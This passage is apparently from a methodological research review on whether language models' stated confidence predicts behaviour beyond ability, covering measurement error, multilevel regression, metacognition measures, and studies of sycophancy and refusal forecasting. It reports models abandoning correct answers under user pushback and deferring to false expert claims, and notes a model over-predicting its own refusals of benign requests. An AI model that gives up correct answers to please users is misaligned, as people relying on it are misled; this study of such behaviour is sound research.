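More data makes this worse, because a larger study is more likely to detect the leftover correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false-positive rate of 76%, instead of the intended 5%, for a study of 30,000 people with weak effects and a reliability of 0.4.

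Even benchmarks with thousands of questions have this problem. Luck largely averages out over so many questions, but each benchmark also tests things other than general ability, and this acts as error when the benchmark stands in for general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues' general factor explained 59% of the variance in scores on Humanity's Last Exam and 89% on GPQA Diamond. If we treat these shares as reliabilities, controlling for Humanity's Last Exam alone would leave a false correlation of 0.42 in the example above, and controlling for GPQA Diamond alone would leave 0.16.

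### Latent-variable models

The standard remedy is to model the error by treating ability as a latent variable, which researchers can't observe directly and infer from several measures. With three benchmarks, they can assume that each score is a multiple of ability plus its own error, and that the errors are unrelated. The benchmarks then correlate only because of ability. If every pair has a correlation of 0.7 and all three reflect ability equally, each has a reliability of 0.7. Researchers use these reliabilities to estimate how confidence and behaviour are related at equal levels of ability rather than at equal scores.

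Westfall and Yarkoni tried both methods on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regression, two measures of the same trait, such as extraversion, often each predicted behaviour independently of the other. In the latent-variable model they almost never did, as one would expect if the questionnaires measured the same traits.

With only one ability score, a researcher can assume a range of reliabilities and see when the result disappears. Writing ρ for the reliability, the corrected partial correlation is

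[ρ × r(C, B) − r(C, A) × r(A, B)] / √[(ρ − r(C, A)²)(ρ − r(A, B)²)].

After correction for measurement error in the ability score, the partial correlation reaches zero when the score's reliability is ρ = r(C, A) × r(A, B) / r(C, B). With r(C, B) at 0.50 and the other two correlations at 0.70 and 0.65, ρ is 0.455 / 0.50 = 0.91. The partial correlation of 0.08 is therefore evidence that confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability only if the ability score's reliability is above 0.91, and few single benchmarks would be that reliable.

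A capability score made from a principal component isn't enough on its own to control for ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis assumes no measurement error, so each benchmark's quirks end up in the score. Kearns fitted latent-variable models to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. In the simplest version, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and the logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability is a proxy for size. That seems too strong, since size left about half of that variation unexplained.

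The result also depended on the scale of the scores. Kearns converted percentages correct to log-odds, after allowing for guessing, because accuracy flattens out near the top and bottom of a test. Kearns then found three factors instead of one dominant factor, whether or not the analysis included model size. The three explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. A researcher who controls for one capability score built from raw percentages may therefore leave other abilities uncontrolled. Repeating the analysis with log-odds and two or three factors is an easy check.

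*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes borrowing another tool from psychology, the multi-trait multi-method design, in which researchers measure each of several traits in several ways. To apply it to confidence, researchers could record confidence as both percentages and labels, and measure accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions. If confidence predicted behaviour only when both came from multiple-choice questions, the question format would probably be the reason.

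Latent-variable models need a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated strong confounding and an ability measure with reliability 0.8. A study needed about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, 400 cases for 0.2, and 1,600 for 0.1. With reliability 0.4, even a correlation of 0.3 took about 1,200 cases. There are enough open models to reach these sample sizes, but most are variants of a few original models, so they are not independent cases.

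### Related models and narrow samples

Models that share a developer or training data tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and measured how often a pair gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so relatedness may be a bigger problem among leading models.

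How much information do related models provide? In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard survey formula then gives the number of independent votes they were worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

At that correlation, any number of models voting on the same questions would be worth at most 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. This figure is not the effective sample size for a correlation across models, because that size depends on how similar related models are in confidence and behaviour.

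The variance of a correlation grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ(C) × ρ(B) when the sample has m models from each developer, where ρ(C) and ρ(B) are the shares of the variance in C and B that lie between developers. With 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and both shares at 0.7, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96, so the 40 models give about as much information as 14 independent ones. The partial correlation needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 0.32 to about 0.55.

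Correlations estimated from a small number of models are imprecise even when the models are unrelated. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, so values between −0.5 and 0.5 could easily arise by chance. Corrections for clustering don't fully solve this problem, because they also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives a minimum of around 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal 5% false-positive rate produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

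A researcher can calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families of models, and can repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that studies with very few independent models describe the models tested and not generalise to others. Generalising to other questions is better supported, since a researcher can draw hundreds of them from a defined population.

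The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found a correlation of 0.50 between scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, across all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

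Narrowing the range of ability can help a study, though. In the example where ability correlates at 0.8 with both confidence and behaviour, if a researcher keeps only similar models, so that the standard deviation of ability falls to 40% of what it was, each correlation with ability drops to 0.47. The correlation that ability produces between confidence and behaviour drops from 0.64 to 0.22. The reliability of the ability score also falls, from 0.9 to 0.59, because its error stays the same while the real differences shrink. Even so, the false partial correlation falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Comparing similar models is sound as long as the researcher doesn't choose them by something that confidence or behaviour also affects, such as popularity.

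### Separating differences within and between models

Multilevel regression handles many models and many questions at once. For model j on question i, let C be stated confidence, p the chance of answering correctly, and a bar the model's average over all questions. Then

B(i, j) = β₀ + β₁[C(i, j) − C̄(j)] + β₂C̄(j) + γ₁[p(i, j) − p̄(j)] + γ₂p̄(j) + u(j) + v(i) + error.

The coefficient β₁ measures how a model's behaviour changes on questions where its confidence is above its own average, with its chance of success held fixed. β₂ measures how behaviour differs between models with different average confidence but equal average accuracy. The terms u(j) and v(i) account for models and questions that produce more of the behaviour for reasons not covered by the other terms. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the same terms go into a logistic regression.

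The first section's two invented models show why within-model and between-model effects should be separated. Confidence made no difference within either model, but the model that was 20 points more confident on average gave in 20 points less often. In an ordinary regression, giving in falls by half a percentage point for each extra point of confidence. That estimate is an average of the within-model slope of 0 and the between-model slope of −1, so it doesn't describe either relationship.

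Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) used this approach for self-reports in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which compared eleven models' reported attitudes and intentions with their behaviour in four tasks. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, calculated a correlation within each model, and pooled the results. They checked the pooled correlations with a regression that separated within-model from between-model differences, and by resampling whole models.

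When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the pooled correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.28. But the averages for individual models ranged from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The narrow interval is for the average of these eleven models, and it would be a poor guide to the correlation in another model. Multilevel regression can show this spread by letting β₁ differ from model to model.

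Adding more questions makes β₁ more precise but does much less for β₂, which has only as many data points as there are models.

### Estimating the chance of success on a question

A question-level study needs p, the model's chance of getting each question right, and there are four common ways to estimate it.

Recording whether the model gets the question right on a single attempt takes the least compute, but it is a very noisy control. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a single outcome has a reliability of one third. Averaging k independent attempts raises the reliability to k / (k + 2). The next table applies this formula to the example in which ability explains everything.

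| Attempts per question | Reliability | Partial correlation left (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 questions, any correlation above about 0.06 is statistically significant, so a study could get a convincing false result even with 20 attempts. Controlling for correctness on one attempt is therefore weak evidence that ability has been controlled for.

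Estimating p takes fewer attempts when a model is more consistent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answers ten times and found that the ten judgements were worth only one or two independent ones. Repeating a judgement therefore adds little evidence about whether an answer is true. But if a model nearly always repeats itself, its p is near 0 or 1, and a few attempts are enough to find out which.

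Repeated attempts also don't show whether the particular answer the model rated was correct. A model might get a question right half the time and notice when it is wrong. If it states its confidence after answering, a researcher should control for both p and the correctness of that answer. Also controlling for log-probability confidence would narrow the question to whether the stated number adds to what the token probabilities already show.

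Another option is to use the share of other models that get the question right. This needs no new model runs if the results already exist, and it doesn't depend on one model's luck. But it measures how hard the question is for models in general, and it is coarser than it looks because related models tend to get the same questions right or wrong. In Kohli's test, all nine models were right on 290 of 1,000 questions and all nine were wrong on 51, so the share was 1 or 0 on about a third of the questions.

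Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, combines information about models and questions. Its three-parameter version, as Kearns sets it out, is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)]).

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a four-option question with c = 0.25 and α = 1, a model with θ = 1 has an 80% chance of answering correctly if β = 0 and a 45% chance if β = 2. After fitting these four parameters to many models' answers, a researcher can estimate p for every model on every question, even if each model attempts each question only once.

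The weakness of item response theory is that it gives two models with the same ability θ the same probability p of answering a question correctly. Suppose a model gets an obscure question right 95 times in 100 because its training data covered the topic, while only 10% of other models get it right. Repeated attempts give p = 0.95, but item response theory might give 0.15. If the model states 90% confidence, that is about right by the first estimate and far too high by the second. Using the second estimate would make the model's firmness on that question look like an effect of confidence beyond ability, when it could be explained by the model's high accuracy on the question.

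Repeated attempts are therefore the best of the four when a researcher can run them. The item-response estimate is most useful as a starting point, which the researcher can correct with a few attempts.

### Metacognitive sensitivity

So far the predictor has been how much confidence a model states. Researchers may also want to compare models' discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. AUROC measures it, but *The future of metacognition research* notes that AUROC still depends on task performance.

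A two-choice task shows how AUROC can rise with ability alone. An observer sees a number whose mean is above zero when the right choice is "yes" and below zero when it is "no". The observer chooses by the number's sign and bases confidence on its distance from zero, which is the best possible strategy. Signal detection theory calls the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, d′, which is also the knowledge score in the over-claiming test. With d′ = 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With d′ = 2, it is right 84% of the time and the AUROC is 0.80. Comparing these AUROCs would suggest that the more accurate observer has more insight, although both judge their own choices as well as their evidence allows.

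Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that such an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a person or model actually gave. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. A model with d′ = 2 and meta-d′ = 1.2 has an M-ratio of 0.6, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) interprets as the model using only part of the available information when judging its answers. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence carries more information than expected, as it might if a model detected an error after committing to its answer.

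The M-ratio does not fully control for ability. In simulations and human data, *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that it still varied somewhat with task performance, though much less than the difference between meta-d′ and d′ did. Its scores were also unreliable when the same people retook the test with the usual number of trials. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared it with many alternatives and found none that clearly did better. Researchers can give a language model far more trials than a person, which may make the scores more reliable.

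Meta-d′ also requires a task with fixed alternatives, so it is undefined for open questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) instead used a measure from information theory and found that four models differed almost twofold in how much their confidence revealed about correctness. Accuracy did not predict these differences. An earlier version of the paper had reported that more accurate models had less insight, but much of that pattern came from automatic scoring biased by answer length. Scoring errors affect both accuracy and every measure of insight, so they can easily create a relationship between the two.

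### Designs that need less adjustment

An experiment can equalise ability before any statistical analysis. Psychologists often do this by adjusting a task's difficulty until each participant is right about equally often. *Intention offloading*, a study of when people set themselves reminders, used this procedure to keep accuracy near 70% on two perceptual tasks, so differences in confidence reflected bias more than skill. For language models, a researcher could pick questions that each model gets right in 65% to 75% of repeated attempts. The researcher should then confirm the rate with fresh attempts, because some questions will have qualified by luck. Each model would answer different questions, which might vary in topic or length, so this design is better for comparisons within a model than between models.

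Another approach is to reduce a model's ability on purpose. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* did this using methods including smaller models, degrading part of what a model remembered, cutting its reasoning short, and storing its parameters with less numerical precision (quantisation). It also tested models that answered from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from. Partial or outdated memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence.

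That study measured confidence but not behaviour, which the same design could also test. Suppose cutting a model's reasoning short and degrading its memory both reduce accuracy from 80% to 60%, but stated confidence falls to 62% with shortened reasoning and stays at 83% with degraded memory. If abstention depends only on ability, the two versions should abstain equally often. If stated confidence predicts abstention beyond ability, the version with degraded memory should abstain less.

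Methods that lower a model's ability may also change its behaviour directly. Quantisation might weaken a model's tendency to decline questions as well as its knowledge, and a smaller model has usually been trained separately. Cutting reasoning short has the advantage of leaving the parameters unchanged, but it may also remove the reasoning that would have led the model to abstain. Agreement between several of these methods would be more persuasive than a result from any one of them.

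A debate between two copies of the same model controls for ability because both sides are equally able. Only one copy can win, so their chances of winning must add up to 100%, whatever the topic. If the chances they state add up to more than that, they are overconfident on average, and no one has to judge the debate to find this out.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, had ten models debate copies of themselves on six policy questions. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech each copy privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The models were told that their opponent was equally capable, but they started at 64.1% on average and finished at 75.2%. In 35% of the debates, both copies finished above 75%. When the models were told that their chance was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

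Ability can't explain an average above 50% in this design. Seeing the opponent's case less fully doesn't explain it either, since each copy was in the same position. In debates without the explicit 50%, average opening confidence ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a small DeepSeek model. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that overconfidence depended on model size or benchmark scores, but such a relationship could easily be missed with ten models and only twelve statements behind each average. The prompt also asked models to treat their confidence as a bet in dollars, which may have encouraged numbers that were not quite probabilities.

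A model's average excess over 50% would be a useful predictor in other studies because it measures a tendency to state high confidence that does not come from being better than the opponent. If it predicted how often models gave in to users or guessed instead of abstaining, that would be evidence that confidence has an effect that general ability did not produce. The study would still be comparing a small number of related models, and ability could still affect the tendency itself.

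### A protocol for a new study

1. State whether the claim is about models or questions, which behaviour it concerns, and which ability could affect both confidence and that behaviour. Preregister the main analysis.
2. Measure ability in runs where the model has to answer, separate from the runs that measure confidence and behaviour. For questions, use at least 20 attempts each, and more if there are thousands of questions. For models, use accuracy on the task plus several benchmarks.
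3. Ask for confidence and test the behaviour in separate conversations, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend. Check that confidence varies and predicts correctness before going further.
4. Check a sample of the marking by hand, especially confident answers marked wrong.
5. Fit a regression with within-model and between-model terms for both confidence and ability, and let the effect of confidence differ between models.
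6. Estimate the reliability of the ability measure, correct for it, and report how low it could go before the result disappeared.
7. Resample whole model families and leave out one developer at a time. With fewer than about 50 independent families, present differences between models as a description of those models.
8. Repeat the test with ability held equal by design, using questions of matched difficulty or deliberately weakened versions of one model.

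## Does confidence predict giving in to a user's pushback?

A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be right to do so. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users who object are right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, implies that a model that was 60% sure of its answer should drop to 39% and switch. A model that was 90% sure should drop to 79% and keep its answer. If both models switch, only the second has given the user's opinion too much weight.

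*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy roughly as moving further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. In practice, it is hard to tell how much movement is justified, because a model seldom has information about how reliable the user is. *BASIL* (2025) describes a test that takes the model's own probability before it is given the evidence, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the updated probability, and compares this with the probability the model reports afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a weaker standard that needs no estimate of the user's reliability. A model may be stubborn or deferential, but on average it should not give in more often when it is more confident.

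So even a sensible model will give in more when it is unsure, and differences in question difficulty could produce the same pattern.

### When repeated answers disagree

In May 2026, Guo and colleagues published MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation), a test that distinguishes between models giving in on firm answers and on uncertain ones. They ran it on six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using hard multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business.

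They asked each question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and computed the entropy H of the answers. They then had the model choose among four options, one of them correct. Next, they added a fifth option, always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. They call switching "pure sycophancy" when H was zero and "uncertainty-driven conformity" when H was higher. The table gives the share of questions on which models switched.

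| Questions | Average of seven models, H = 0 | Average, H > 0 | Llama 3.3 70B, H = 0 | Llama, H > 0 | Olmo 3.1 32B, H = 0 | Olmo, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 48.2% | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 54.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.0% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 10.0% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 4.6% |

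Llama shows the strongest effect. It switched on 77% of the economics questions where its answers had any entropy. A model with no preference between its old answer and the new option would switch half the time, so Llama favoured the wrong suggestion on these questions. But its overall switching rate in economics was 9.9%, which implies that only about 4% of the questions, or some 35 of 844, had any entropy. Two thirds of its switches came from questions where all 100 answers had agreed. Knowing only whether entropy was zero would separate the questions on which Llama switched from the rest with an AUROC of just 0.66.

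Olmo's answers varied much more often, on up to three quarters of the questions in some areas. Yet entropy made little difference to how often it switched, and none in treatment or business. Across all seven models, excluding every question with entropy above zero lowers the average switching rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points in each area.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the differences between models either. On diagnosis questions, Olmo was one of the least consistent models but switched 13% of the time, while Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time on about nine in ten questions but switched 41% of the time. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but comparing only model averages could easily have suggested that uncertainty makes models less likely to switch.

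The label "pure sycophancy" is too strong for this experiment. A model that would pick a different option 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of giving 100 identical answers, and about a 60% chance of giving 50, so zero entropy in a finite sample doesn't prove certainty. In the main runs, the user only asked the model to consider an alternative, without disagreeing. Switching on 29% of firm diagnosis answers after this mild prompt may reflect general suggestibility more than a tendency to please the user. Still, models usually switched more when the user endorsed the new option, and more again when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. They also switched more when the suggestion was a wrong answer they had often picked themselves.

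MUSE measures sampling entropy, not stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found the two almost unrelated in small models, so we can't assume that Llama would have reported low confidence on the questions where it changed its answer.

Guo and colleagues also did not control for ability. They counted switches from right and wrong answers together, and the model often tends to get a question wrong when its answers to it vary. Their repeated samples would let them separate uncertainty from ability. For example, a model might get two questions right half the time. On one, its mistakes all fall on a single wrong option, so its answers have an entropy of 1 bit. On the other, its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, so the entropy is 1.8 bits. If the model gave in more on the second question, uncertainty would predict a difference in behaviour that ability did not.

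### Confident answers that models abandon

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) could measure how far models overreact to advice because they told the model exactly how reliable the advice was. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then saw advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. They measured Gemma's confidence using rescaled log-probabilities.

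When Gemma received advice against its answer and could not see that answer in the prompt, the rate at which it switched answers dropped sharply above a certain level of confidence. An ideal reasoner choosing between two options switches only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the advice | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
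|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma's confidence clearly predicted which answers it would give up, but it gave up far too many. Even when advice was right only 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss here, Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence was above 77%. Its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

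After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer, compared with 85% when it didn't. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. That fits the view that confidence reflects commitment, as does the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models state higher confidence in answers that appear as their own.

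Some answers changed even without advice. If a model gives one option a 60% probability and the other 40%, two random draws will differ 48% of the time. At 95% and 5%, they will differ 9.5% of the time. So a model will change its answer more often by chance alone when it is less confident. Kumaran and colleagues found a linear relationship between confidence and changes of answer when Gemma answered again with no new information and its first answer hidden. An experiment on pushback therefore needs a control in which the user just asks again. MUSE mostly avoids the problem, because switching there means choosing an option the model hadn't seen when it first answered.

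In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small models multiple-choice questions and objected to each answer in the way users often do: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write freely before choosing again. For the three larger models, the probability of the chosen letter predicted which initially correct answers they would abandon, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the model and the length of the reply.

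The models were only somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer when they had given it a high probability. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given at least 90% probability, compared with 13.6% of all its correct answers on MMLU. For OLMo-2 7B, the figures were 12.8% and 19.7%. However, these are raw probabilities, which can be much too high. The correction that Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma would turn a raw 90% on a two-option question into 66%. Qwen may need a different correction, but some of these answers were probably less secure than their raw probabilities suggest.

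Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity before the objection arrived. Adding its output to letter probability raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs. So the models' internal activity before the user objects helps predict whether they will give in, even after accounting for letter probability, and the remaining variation is partly due to something other than chance in the conversation.

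### Firmness and pressure

An answer changes when pressure outweighs the firmness with which the model held it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual rate of changed answers mixes the two. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured them separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a correct and a wrong option and defined its truth margin as

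S = ln P(correct) − ln P(wrong).

A model gives in when pressure lowers S by more than its starting value. Suppose pressure lowers S by 3. If a model starts with 90% on the correct answer, S falls from 2.2 to −0.8 and the model changes its answer. If it starts with 99%, S falls from 4.6 to 1.6 and the model still gives the correct answer 83%. Only the second model looks resistant, even though pressure lowered S by the same amount in both cases.

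De Marez and colleagues applied 13 kinds of social pressure to the same questions. Models gave in 17% of the time when the user suggested a wrong answer but was very unsure of it, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when an expert endorsed it. Details about the user, such as being a professor, changed less than 1% of answers when no answer was suggested. Since the starting answers were the same throughout, the model's initial confidence can't explain these differences.

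*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that a user can sway a model more by naming an answer than by expressing disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. It abandoned 77 of those answers when the user only stated a wrong one, but 30 when the user said the model was wrong and offered a wrong answer. It abandoned 71 when the user objected without offering an alternative, and five when it was asked again and told not to change its answer unless it was sure the answer was wrong.

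Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chatbot, mostly made models firmer. On the same questions, it raised the median truth margin by 10.75 and reduced the rate of giving in from 23.3% to 16.3%. It also spread the margins more widely, and relative to that spread, tuned models were not detectably harder to push. De Marez and colleagues therefore warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to talk out of correct answers, even if its accuracy and calibration looked fine.

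Tuning made models more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. It helped consistently above 7 billion parameters, but results for smaller models were mixed, and where tuning reduced robustness, the drop tended to be large. Larger tuned models also gave in less, whereas Ren and colleagues, using a different benchmark, had found more sycophancy in the more capable chat models of 2024.

These results don't show an effect of confidence beyond ability, because the truth margin combines confidence and ability. The margin is large and positive only when the model strongly favours the right answer. A model that strongly favours a wrong answer has a negative margin, and De Marez and colleagues excluded such cases.

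### Counting only answers that were first correct

Many researchers try to control for ability by counting only the questions a model answers correctly before any pushback. This excludes cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another. It also makes the failure clear, since the model gave up a correct answer.

Comparing models only on the questions they first answered correctly doesn't equalise their ability, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Imagine two models that both give in on 10% of the four-option questions they know and 60% of those they guess. The stronger model knows 80 of 100 questions and guesses 5 of the other 20 correctly. The weaker one knows 40 and guesses 15 of the other 60 correctly. Among correct answers, the stronger model gives in 13% of the time and the weaker one 24%. The weaker model therefore looks nearly twice as sycophantic, although both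 give in at the same rate on questions they know and at the same rate on questions they guess.

The same objection applies to comparisons of right and wrong answers within a model. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a wrong suggestion to the original question and tested six older models, with and without reasoning. In 23 of 24 comparisons, models adopted the suggestion more often on questions they had got wrong without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, did so on 45% of the questions it had got wrong and 17% of those it had got right. Feng and colleagues suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. But they didn't measure confidence, and lack of knowledge explains the result equally well.

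Stricter filters remove more guesses. De Marez and colleagues also required a model to answer correctly at least once in 20 attempts without seeing any options, and for half of the questions they kept, it did so at least 19 times. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model still got right when the options swapped places. Under pushback without a suggested answer, the full set of filters left only 12 usable examples for Gemma-2-9B. Strict filters also narrow the range of confidence, which makes any link between confidence and giving in harder to detect.

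*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) used the simple filter. It tested three models on the same questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, then challenged their answers without suggesting alternatives. The models often abandoned more of their correct answers in the languages where they were more accurate. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B got 70% of questions about common misconceptions right in English and abandoned 64% of those answers. In Japanese, it got 60% right and abandoned only 10% of those.

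The three models tended to give in more often on correct answers in languages where they were more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.83 across two sets of questions. Lucky guesses can't easily explain this, since they would make models look more sycophantic in their weaker languages. But each correlation is based on only six languages, with 100 questions in each, and a correlation of 0.8 from six data points is not significant at the 5% level. In a multilevel regression, the relationship was also positive in five of six cases, but clearly so in only one. These results are good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will stand by its correct answers, but only weak evidence that it makes the model give in more often.

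Counting only correct answers also hides any good that pushback does. When the models in this study abandoned a wrong answer, they landed on the right one 40% to 45% of the time. Lee gives a rule for the overall effect. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of right answers a model abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

so pushback helps whenever a is below c / (c + k). With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The break-even accuracy is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so "Are you sure?" raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. With replies limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned fewer right answers (8.4%) but corrected only 12.3% of wrong ones, and accuracy fell slightly. A model that looks firmer may simply have had less room to reconsider.

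### The missing evidence on stated confidence

So far, every link between measured confidence and giving in is based on sampling entropy or token probabilities. Stated confidence needs its own test because it can be a much weaker predictor of correctness. In Tran's conversations, it predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct with an AUROC of only 0.56, while token probabilities and P(True) both reached 0.85.

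When the user only asked the model to answer again, its average stated confidence fell by 10 percentage points and its token-probability confidence rose by 14, although accuracy hardly changed. Other models showed different patterns; Phi-4's stated confidence, for example, rose. Tran had predicted that persuasion would raise Qwen's stated confidence, but it fell by 17 points. A confidence rating taken after pushback may therefore partly measure the model's reaction to being questioned. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this by having a model write down its claims and its confidence in them before it reads the user's reply.

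*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closest to testing stated confidence with a control for ability. It tested eight models on prompts containing false information that contradicted their prior knowledge. Models that reported lower confidence in their written reasoning followed the false information more often, even after controlling for how well known the question's subject was. Each extra unit of confidence lowered the odds of following it by about 38%.

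The effect was small in any one model. The six significant correlations ranged from −0.16 to −0.23, so confidence accounted for 2% to 5% of the variance in those models' decisions. Fame is also only a rough measure of how likely a model is to get a particular question right. Following a false statement in a prompt is not quite the same as giving in to a user who objects.

Other results give little reason to expect a strong effect. De Marez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 switched answers despite stating 98.9% confidence. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.07 between confidence and correctness in reasoning models under repeated pushback. A defence that used the models' confidence to keep them from giving in worked worse than the same defence with random confidence values.

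Entropy and token probabilities help predict which answers a model will give up, though models also abandon many answers that look firm by either measure. None of these studies recorded stated confidence before a user's pushback and then compared answers that the model was equally likely to get right. Whether stated confidence predicts giving in to pushback, beyond what ability predicts, is therefore still untested. Tran's measures disagree with one another, which is a good reason not to assume that results for entropy or token probabilities also hold for stated confidence.

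## Does confidence predict refusal of harmful requests?

A model's confidence that an answer is correct differs from its confidence that it will refuse a request. A model can be highly confident in an answer and equally confident that it will refuse to give that answer. Nearly all the direct evidence on refusal concerns models' predictions of whether they will refuse.

The ability most likely to make a model's forecasts of its own refusals accurate is recognising harmful requests, so a researcher has to control for that as well as for general capability.

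### Forecasts of refusal

Gondil's study (April 2026) used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Each topic had five clearly safe requests (level 1), five edgy but benign (level 2), ten borderline (level 3), five likely harmful (level 4) and five clearly harmful (level 5). Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900.

A model predicted whether it would refuse each request, and rated its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. It then received the request in a new conversation. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

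Gondil scored the yes-or-no predictions with d′, the knowledge score of the over-claiming test, and the criterion c, which is that test's bias score with the sign reversed. Here H is the share of refused requests on which the model had predicted refusal, and F is the share of answered requests on which it had also predicted refusal:

d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusal.

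Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted compliance 3 times. Gondil doesn't say how many requests the model refused, but about 235 of the 900 fits the other results. After a small correction that prevents infinite values, H is 232.5 / 236 = 0.985 and F is 60.5 / 666 = 0.091. Their z-scores are 2.175 and −1.336, so d′ = 3.51 and c = −0.42.

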